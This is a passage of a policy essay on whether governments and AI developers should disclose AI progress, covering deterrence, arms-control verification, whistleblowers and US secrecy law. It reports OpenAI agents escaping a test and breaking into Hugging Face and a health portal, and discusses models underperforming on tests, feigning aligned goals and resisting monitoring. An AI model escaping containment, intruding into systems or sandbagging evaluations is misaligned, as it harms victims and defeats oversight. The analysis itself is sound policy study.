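A government could also prove this capability while giving up little of it, by showing the rival one serious flaw in the rival's own software. The rival could then fix that flaw, but the model could still find others. The rival's best response would be to search its code with a comparable model of its own. Open-weight models trailed the leaders in cybersecurity by only six or seven months in October 2026, so the rival might not have to wait long for one. A government that keeps such a model secret for its military value is therefore protecting an advantage that may last less than a year.

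The naval strategist James Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that governments disclose what a weapon can do, such as hit ships at a given distance, while hiding the technical data that would help an enemy defeat it. This matches the distinction between progress information and technical content. The United States may have gone further with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Green and Long describe how it apparently let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked while feeding it false details about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the technology.

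Governments can also gain by appearing stronger than they are. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because their upper decks were crowded with missiles and antennae, while better American ships carried their missiles hidden in the hull. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to provoke rivals into spending on defences against something they only partly understand. Foreign governments therefore have good reason to doubt official statements about AI progress, especially dramatic ones made without evidence.

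### Whether secrecy prevents or provokes an attack

Secrecy could make an attack more likely by leading each side to imagine the worst. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), warns that a state unsure whether an opponent is about to gain an advantage may find preventive war attractive. A state that thinks it has time to respond is less likely to strike. The American missile build-up of the late 1950s was based partly on inflated estimates of Soviet strength, and a government might react similarly to a foreign AI project it cannot see.

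Secrecy can also leave a state unprepared. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold, fitting a century of work into ten years. A country that relied on hidden submarines for nuclear deterrence could find them exposed decades before it planned to replace them. The early work might take place inside a data centre, where foreign intelligence agencies would see few of the usual signs of weapons research.

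In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps sees the danger mainly in a long period of ambiguity before human-level general AI arrives, and thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. But Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers and governments to neglect safety and security.

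Public news of a milestone could also cause the attack that secrecy was meant to prevent. In a simple model, a state attacks a rival's AI project if

probability that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage × harm from that advantage > cost of attacking

Suppose the state would lose 100 from the harm and 40 from attacking, so it attacks when it puts the probability above 40%. Suppose also that disclosure is complete and believable, and comes early enough for an attack to work.

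| Estimate before any news | If progress stays secret | If progress is public |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never attacks | Attacks in the 30% of cases where the threat is real |
| 50% | Always attacks, and is wrong half the time | Attacks in the 50% of cases where the threat is real |

Secrecy prevents an attack in the first row but causes needless attacks in the second, so whether openness makes an attack more likely depends on how suspicious the rival already is. A government considering secrecy would need to know how suspicious its rivals are, and they have reasons to hide it.

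Secrecy also affects the estimate. If countries with nothing to hide usually said so to calm suspicious rivals, a rival would treat silence as a sign that a country was hiding something. That would reduce the benefit in the first row.

The timing of an announcement also matters. If a developer announces that it expects to reach a dangerous milestone by March, rivals have a reason to act before then. Once the developer has reached it, an attack may be pointless or may provoke retaliation with the new capability. But automating AI research might take months to produce a military advantage, so even an announcement of success could warn rivals while they still have time to act.

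Restraint can be easier when the public doesn't know about a foreign milestone. A leader who learns of one from a secret report can choose to wait, but may face demands for a response if voters read about it in the news. This argument seems stronger for modest advances than for one that a government thinks threatens its survival.

The harm in the model may be much smaller than governments fear. Pruet and colleagues distinguish gradual improvement in AI, which gives the weaker state little reason to attack, from abrupt improvement, which gives it more. Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. Both sides would still be vulnerable to retaliation. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so an exaggerated fear could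 still start a war. Disclosing an AI model's failures might then do more for peace than disclosing its successes, though it would also show an adversary what the AI couldn't do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. States can use progress information to judge whether such a promise is urgent, but this information can't make the promise credible.

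### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it, or that might escape its developer's control. Each would sabotage a threatening project first, starting with covert interference in training and escalating, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none should gain by rushing towards superintelligence alone. Fudenberg and Koh note that such a threat might also sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

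The proposal depends heavily on intelligence gathering. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can retaliate after an attack, and it usually knows when it has been attacked. Under this proposal, a state has to act before its rival's AI becomes too powerful to stop. It therefore needs to detect dangerous progress early and avoid acting against harmless projects.

Critics doubt that states could see this much. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, and trade records may show how many chips it has, but neither shows what a model inside it has learned. Pruet and colleagues think an adversary may find it essentially impossible to observe advances made within a small data centre. States could also have little time to act. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof 11 days after it began training the model responsible. A foreign government that needed a month to notice a new capability and prepare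 a response would have been too late, although a military advantage would probably take longer to develop than a proof.

It's also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI research becomes automated gradually, without a distinct event like a nuclear launch, and a government might disagree with its own experts about when a project had become intolerable. Mueller adds that covert sabotage can be hard to attribute, which weakens threats of retaliation. The target might blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack.

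Supporters have several replies. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to reveal a great deal, because AI companies guard their secrets poorly and frontier training has so far needed large, conspicuous facilities. Deterrence also doesn't require states to detect everything their rivals do, since a state may hold back if it thinks it will probably be discovered. States that are not seeking dominance have a reason to show it, so the proposal includes greater transparency and inspections to reduce mistaken attacks.

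The reply about espionage becomes weaker as the companies' security improves. Governments want developers to protect their model weights from thieves, and the same locks, vetting and encryption would hide their progress from foreign spies. A country that wanted to protect its technical content and still rely on this form of deterrence would have to disclose its progress deliberately. If it classified its milestones as well, its rivals would have to guess when to attack.

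### What monitoring reveals besides compliance

A treaty to limit AI development would also require each side to know what the other was doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such knowledge causes most of the difficulty in arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch a cheat (their "transparency requirement"), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (their "security requirement").

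Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if the other side catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − q) × 30 < q × 20

where q is the chance of detection, so q must be above 60%. If inspections that thorough would also reveal where to aim missiles, the state might accept only enough monitoring to give a 40% chance. No level of monitoring then satisfies both sides, and they can't make a deal. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, Coe and Vaynman show that some level would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

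Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The remaining inspections could not reassure the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors might discover weaknesses. The great powers still limited their largest warships, because spies could count them without inspections.

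AI is much harder to count than battleships. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and are used throughout the economy. Monitors would therefore need access to both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

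Progress information might allow a narrower agreement. Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model able to do more than half of its developer's AI research. A test score would be direct evidence of whether a model exceeds that limit, and it wouldn't reveal the training method or the location of a data centre. If an evaluator reported only whether each declared model was above or below the limit, the two states would learn even less about each other. This would satisfy the security requirement much more easily than a tour of the data centre would.

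The transparency requirement is harder to meet. A state could submit a weak model for testing and keep a stronger one elsewhere. To rule that out, monitors would have to account for the country's large computing facilities, many of which also hold commercial and military secrets. A model might also perform below its real ability during the test, and the obvious checks for this involve closer access to the model and its training.

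Even a bare score can endanger the country that reports it. A hostile government might infer from a low score that its rival is behind and that this is a good moment to apply pressure, much as Britain feared. Reporting "below the limit" instead of the exact figure would reduce this risk.

Information about progress can therefore do much to verify a limit on known projects, but it can't by itself show that there are no others. Methods of proving a claim without revealing how a system works could partly solve this problem, provided that the proof covers all the relevant computers. Until such proofs are possible, an agreement would probably have to combine disclosed test results with each side's own intelligence about undeclared projects.

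### How a delay rewards secret cheating

Even if each side eventually discovers what the other has done, it may be too late. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a slower pace without a government forcing them. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

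In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's deployed capability is ahead of safety research. If either firm's capability gets ahead, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

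The firms agree to advance together at speed g. If either sees the other go faster, it races at full speed from then on. The difficulty is the deployment lag, L. A cheat can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of

L × (1 − g)

A state that cheats by racing gets ahead before its rival notices. Once the rival starts racing too, both move at full speed, so the rival never closes the gap. The rival's threat to race still makes cheating less attractive, but the longer the rival takes to notice and respond, the larger the cheat's permanent lead.

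At intermediate levels of risk, the agreement can hold only if

B(L) ≤ P

where B(L) is the value of cheating when the lag is L, and P is the value of keeping the agreement. Because B(L) rises with the lag, there is a longest lag, L*, at which the agreement can survive.

If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the formulas are fairly short:

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

B(L) = (1 − x) / (r − α + βg + λ) + x / (r − α + β + λ)

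x = e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)L)

Here α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them, r is the rate at which the firms discount the future, and λ is the risk of disaster per unit of time. The first part of B(L) covers the time before the rival responds, and the second covers the time after.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400. Cheating is worth:

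| Deployment lag (L) | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.380 | Yes |
| 0.27 | 0.400 | Just |
| 0.50 | 0.418 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.436 | No |

The longest detection lag the agreement can survive is about 0.27, which would give a cheat a lead of about 0.13. The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the risk is higher, because a cheat has more to lose from the race that follows. With the other values unchanged, the limit is 0.09 at a risk of 0.6 and 0.61 at a risk of 0.9. At a risk below 0.5, racing is so profitable that even instant detection can't sustain the agreement. At a risk of 1 or above, the firms can sustain it however long the lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it.

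These units don't convert neatly into months. If one unit were a year, the limit would be about 14 weeks, but firms would value a dollar of profit next year at only five cents today. At an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, with everything else scaled to match, the limit would be about eight years, but racing would raise a firm's profits by only about 7% a year. Neither case describes the AI industry well, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not a safe number of months.

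The true limit may be shorter than the model implies, because a developer that secretly used a new AI system to speed up its research could build a lead larger than L × (1 − g). The model also assumes that each firm eventually sees exactly what the other did. In practice, a firm might mistake the other's lucky result for cheating and end the agreement.

Faster disclosure makes cooperation possible in cases where a long delay would rule it out, but it doesn't guarantee that the firms will cooperate. Even without a lag, racing is also an equilibrium at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing down alone.

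Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, work inside the company. The lag that matters is how long the other party to the agreement takes to learn of a breach. An evaluator who promptly warned that party would shorten the lag just as well as a public announcement, without alerting every other government that might consider an attack.

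## Who inside a country needs to know

A confidential warning of that kind could preserve a treaty without informing voters, legislators or most officials in the developer's own country. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, argues in a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project that keeping them ignorant of the most advanced AI would be dangerous and wrong.

### Kokotajlo's argument

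The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kokotajlo defines as AI at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. He sees a good chance that a company will train it before the decade ends. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer can hide the system for months. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff will know what it can do, and because it does much of the research itself, fewer people need to be told.
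2. The leaders will want to hide it, and in the meantime they will use it to build stronger systems.
3. A few dozen people will therefore judge whether the system is safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their worries to act on.
4. Such a group is likely to make mistakes, including trusting a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals.
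5. Even if the system is safe, the same group will hold unprecedented power and may abuse it.
6. Foreign intelligence services will learn of the system anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the domestic public in the dark.

Kokotajlo compares the third step to a dispute before the first atomic test, when some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued, and concluded that the test was safe. He expects similar disputes over AI, with fewer calculations and more speculation. The White House will hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak.

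He also explains why even a company leader who wanted to seize power would tell the President. If the President knew nothing, an employee who exposed the project might lead the White House to shut it down. A President who had already agreed to keep the secret would see that employee as a traitor.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AGI aggressively. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear, though the evidence on this is mixed. He had also hoped to prevent abuse by making sure that well-meaning people reached AGI first, but now thinks they would be tempted to abuse it too.

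Kokotajlo proposes much more than announcing milestones. Once a model reached a set score, the developer would publish its best internal results and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system does not endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case without prior approval, and at least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models. He expects these measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Most of that gain would depend on access to the models, so the case for publishing progress information alone has to rest on a smaller benefit.

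### Where the premises hold

Two incidents in 2026 support the claim that a capability can stay hidden, but only while it stays inside the company. In both, the victims were affected by a capability before they knew whose it was. In July, an OpenAI agent running partly on an unreleased prototype escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June, and the prime minister complained that the company took "way too long" to tell his government, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

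Companies also have reason to reveal their progress, because they need to impress investors, recruits and customers. Their employees gossip, too. But a company that had automated its research would need fewer recruits, and it could earn money from weaker models while keeping the best one to itself. Its AI workers would be easier to supervise than human ones, since the company can read everything they write and erase what they remember. Keeping progress secret for several months seems plausible under those conditions, but several years seems much less so.

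The picture of a few dozen insiders fits a future project better than today's companies. More than a thousand employees of leading developers signed a public letter in July calling for slower development. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, examine internal records, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Anthropic has since offered METR "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But the companies decide how much outsiders see. OpenAI redacted some findings METR could share from a later pilot, and Anthropic's offer excludes its model designs.

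A wider circle may make fewer mistakes if it adds independent reviewers. Suppose each independent reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing a hidden flaw. Thirty of them would all miss it 21% of the time. If the thirty share an employer, a deadline and the same assumptions, they may be worth only five independent reviewers, who would all miss it 77% of the time. Adding 20 independent outsiders would cut that to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a group's independence can matter more than its size. Outsiders also need something to examine. METR and Redwood were able to show how large the attack on Hugging Face was, and how badly the agents had behaved, because OpenAI gave them records and not just a press release.

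The premise about power depends more directly on concealment. Someone seizing a government ordinarily needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to help. A group with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them. Courts, legislators, the armed forces and rival companies could still resist, for example by refusing to connect the system to anything important, but only if they knew what it could do. The group would therefore almost have to hide the capability until it was too late for others to respond.

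Disclosure would not be a complete defence. The public might know exactly what a model could do without knowing whose instructions it followed, because that depends on how the developer uses the model rather than on its capability. Charnock and colleagues' proposals for reporting on internal deployment come closer to addressing this, because they cover privileged work such as maintaining a company's core infrastructure. A group that already controlled the model could also announce the model and proceed anyway.

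Kokotajlo's last premise has good historical support, since Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than most of Congress did. But Stalin distrusted his spies' reports until Hiroshima. If Chinese leaders were as suspicious of a stolen memo about an American milestone, a public announcement could still change their plans, and secrecy would protect more than Kokotajlo thinks.

### Uses of the bare fact

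Legislators may gain the most from progress information, because several proposed American laws depend on what a model can do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists some of them. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Legislators would not need the training recipe for either law, but the secretary cannot suspend work on a model without knowing about it, and a ban defined by capability is hard to enforce while the capability is secret.

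Critics of a developer's safety arguments can also make limited use of a milestone reported without technical detail. Some of these arguments rest on the claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm. If the developer disclosed that the model now does most of the company's research, critics could show that such an argument needs replacing. They would need test results, and probably access to the model, to judge the replacement.

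For workers, the value of early notice depends on how long they need to adjust. Three months' warning that AI can do most software research would do little for a student halfway through a four-year degree, but it could help a union about to sign a contract or a labour ministry deciding which retraining courses to fund. Defenders of computer networks can do much more with a few months' notice, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos is the best test of that claim so far.

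### Mythos as a warning to defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published the model's test scores and described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

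Anthropic did not release the model to the general public or publish the details of unfixed flaws. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. This method lets Anthropic prove a capability without giving attackers the means to use it.

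Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement, so they were warned before the public was. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary to give the industry time to prepare.

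The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. An initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. By October, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the data came from only 33 organisations. The table combines these figures with a November count from Anthropic (2026).

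| Date | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| October | All flaws found by 33 organisations and Anthropic | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches |
| 2 November | All open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 629 |

Fixes thus amount to 7% to 14% of the flaws, depending on the count. Outsiders dispute even these figures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported in November that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger can't capture all the programme's benefits, since Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws in one release, but the gap between 217 and 629 still needs explaining.

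Most of this work needed the model itself, so it is evidence for giving defenders early access. The effect of the announcement alone is harder to see. Anthropic says the announcement prompted many other organisations to check their code with models already on the market. In the three weeks after the company launched a security tool based on one such model, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than the open-source maintainers patched in seven months, because the customers were fixing their own code. Some of these customers would probably have bought the tool even without the announcement.

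Governments reacted within months. In early June President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. The administration then imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July the White House created "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse to coordinate the response to flaws found by AI. Other events may have contributed to all three decisions.

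Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft joined the programme as partners. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners in June, though it did so at the government's request. None of this shows that rivals sped up because of the announcement. Anthropic had expected them to build similar models soon anyway, which was its main reason for hurrying the defenders.

### The case for silence

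An announcement can reach attackers as easily as defenders. Any criminal group that read about Mythos would have learned that AI could find serious flaws in every major browser, and could have started searching with whatever models it had. The danger is greatest when defenders are slow, and by November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws. But withholding the announcement would have helped only until another developer built a comparable model, and maintainers would have lost that time for fixing flaws.

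Companies also have a commercial motive to exaggerate. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not support with details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which goes too far, since the UK AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) shows that some of the flaws were less serious than they seemed. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

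Repeated exaggeration would make people ignore a true warning. Secrecy seems a poor remedy, because Garrity could find the discrepancy only after Anthropic published its ledger. Regulators can also punish false claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission has already charged two investment advisers with overstating their use of AI, and both settled.

A government might also reasonably fear that news of a dramatic milestone would alarm the public and produce bad laws. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack led Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, to resign in September with a warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and members of Congress promoted a series of bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that legislation couldn't be rushed.

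Congress has shown little sign of hurrying so far. When the alarm peaked, the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. The executive branch moved faster but less steadily, imposing the export controls on Anthropic's models in June and withdrawing them before the month ended, after members of both parties demanded to know their legal basis. Public pressure doesn't explain that episode very well, and officials with secret information could have made the same mistake while fewer people were in a position to correct it.

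Advocates of silence can answer that a democracy needs only the public's representatives to be informed. The intelligence committees in Congress already oversee the spy agencies, largely in closed sessions, and a similar group of legislators could do the same for AI. This would address part of Kokotajlo's worry, particularly if the group included opponents of the President. But his example of the Manhattan Project shows how limited such oversight can be. Officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed money, and those leaders got it approved by colleagues who didn't know what it was for.

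Who needs to be briefed depends on who has to act. Briefing a few dozen legislators and officials may be enough if the only sensible response to a milestone is a decision about military spending. But a secret briefing in Washington can't reach thousands of companies that need to repair their software. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers who would never receive a security clearance.

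### Employees who know

When a company and its overseers both stay silent, the public depends on employees for information. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that in 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter on this problem. Under confidentiality agreements, staff who spoke out could lose shares they had already earned. The signers, who included Kokotajlo, asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and for a promise that companies would not retaliate against people who went public after those channels had failed. They accepted that trade secrets should stay protected.

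Congress has not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report security lapses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger.

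A milestone by itself may be none of these. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model now does most of the company's research, but the company has broken no law and had no security lapse. The engineer could claim protection only by arguing that automated research was itself a specific danger and that the company had failed to respond to it. The bill is also meant to create safe ways to report to the federal government, so an engineer who posted the news on social media would have a weaker claim. Existing reporting duties could help, because a company that concealed a milestone it was legally required to report would be breaking the law.

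Classification would increase the penalties for disclosure. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks dismissal and a lawsuit, while someone who gives a reporter classified information about national defence can go to prison under the Espionage Act. Federal whistleblower law does not protect public disclosures of classified information, but it does protect some disclosures to inspectors general and to Congress, mostly by government employees and contractors. Since the government generally can't classify a company's findings about its own model, classification would matter most to staff who worked on a government contract or learned of a milestone through a secret government test.

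OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, shows how uncertain an employee's position can be even without classification. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired them about a week later.

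The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and says the company fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says managers accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. All three believe the stated reasons were a pretext.

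OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said the researchers' public letter had left out "a significant breach of trust", but did not say what the breach was. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include embedding outside auditors in the company. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi notes that OpenAI would have endorsed these recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, but accepts that it may have legal reasons for not giving details. The public evidence isn't enough to show which account is right.

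The suspected leak concerned model designs, which are technical content, so the case does not show that OpenAI punishes people for revealing milestones. But safety researchers can't always separate the two. If a new design makes a model harder to monitor, an employee who warns outsiders also gives them a hint about the design. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

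## What the law lets a government forbid, and what it makes developers reveal

An employee who reveals a milestone may be breaking a contract with the company, but the company can waive that contract and announce the milestone itself. To stop the company, the United States government would need a law that covers a private firm's statements about its own product. None of the main secrecy laws clearly does, because they mostly control technical content or information the government already holds.

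### Classification and contracts

The executive order on classification covers only information the government controls, which generally excludes a developer's findings about its own model. *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* quotes a 1986 Defense Department rule that applied this limit to private research. Officials could classify a product of nongovernment research only if it used or revealed classified information they had already shared with the developer, or if the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Paying a developer to build a model might create such an interest, but buying ten thousand chatbot subscriptions presumably would not.

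A developer gives up some of its freedom to publish when it takes on secret government work. The classification order reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* requires people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified information. Contractors who disclose it, even through negligence, can lose their access. A contractor who produces something new that seems to need classification must also protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A developer that automated AI research under a defence contract might therefore have to stay silent about it for up to 30 days while the agency decided whether to classify it.

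Contracts can also restrict unclassified facts. A standard Defense Department clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a contract or its programme without written approval, except for facts already public and some fundamental research. This clause is probably the government's easiest way to restrict the announcement of a milestone that includes no technical detail. But it binds only companies that accept it, and even a developer that accepts it could still announce results from a separate commercial project.

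Courts have enforced secrecy agreements strictly against individuals. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that he had to hand over his profits, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

### Two statutes that reach private ideas

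Two older statutes restrict ideas that private people develop with their own money. A U.S. House committee studied both, along with controls on cryptography, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

The Atomic Energy Act is the stronger of the two. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains the government's theory that this secrecy extends even to information that did not come from the government.

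Congress has created no equivalent for AI, and the Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover a statement that a model automates research or breaks into networks. A statement that a model can design a working hydrogen bomb would be a harder case. A correct design would be Restricted Data even if a machine produced it. The statement alone contains no design, but the Energy Department could object if the company also explained which parts of the design the model got right.

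Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the government can keep a private invention secret on much weaker evidence of harm than a court would need to stop a newspaper from publishing. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would be detrimental to national security, the patent commissioner must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. An order ordinarily lasts a year, but officials can keep renewing it. The owner can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation.

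Disclosing an invention covered by a patent secrecy order is a crime. In a case that Open Casebook reprints, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied for a patent in 2007. They received a secrecy order in 2009, at the Air Force's request, and another in 2013. The Air Force refused to pay them anything, but in 2015 a federal court allowed their claim for compensation to proceed.

This power depends on someone applying for a patent. A milestone is not an invention, and a developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets files nothing for the patent office to suppress. If a company applied to patent a method of automating research, an order could stop it from describing the method, but could stop it from saying "we have automated our research" only if that sentence counted as material information about the invention.

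### Export controls

American export rules can apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as exporting it. A public announcement reaches foreigners everywhere, so it matters whether the rules cover statements about capability.

The State Department restricts "technical data" about weapons and other military items, including information required to design, make, operate, test or repair them. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Technical data* excludes "basic marketing information on function or purpose or general system descriptions of defense articles". A manufacturer can therefore advertise what its missile is for without an export licence, but this exclusion doesn't allow it to publish a classified range or speed.

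For commercial goods with possible military uses, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item. Many controls cover only technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance.

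The bureau gives the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. With three production techniques, it can run at up to 399. Adding two more lets it reach 400, so only those two are controlled. A competitor who reads "our product runs at 450 megahertz" learns that this speed is feasible, but the sentence contains neither controlled technique, so this definition doesn't cover it.

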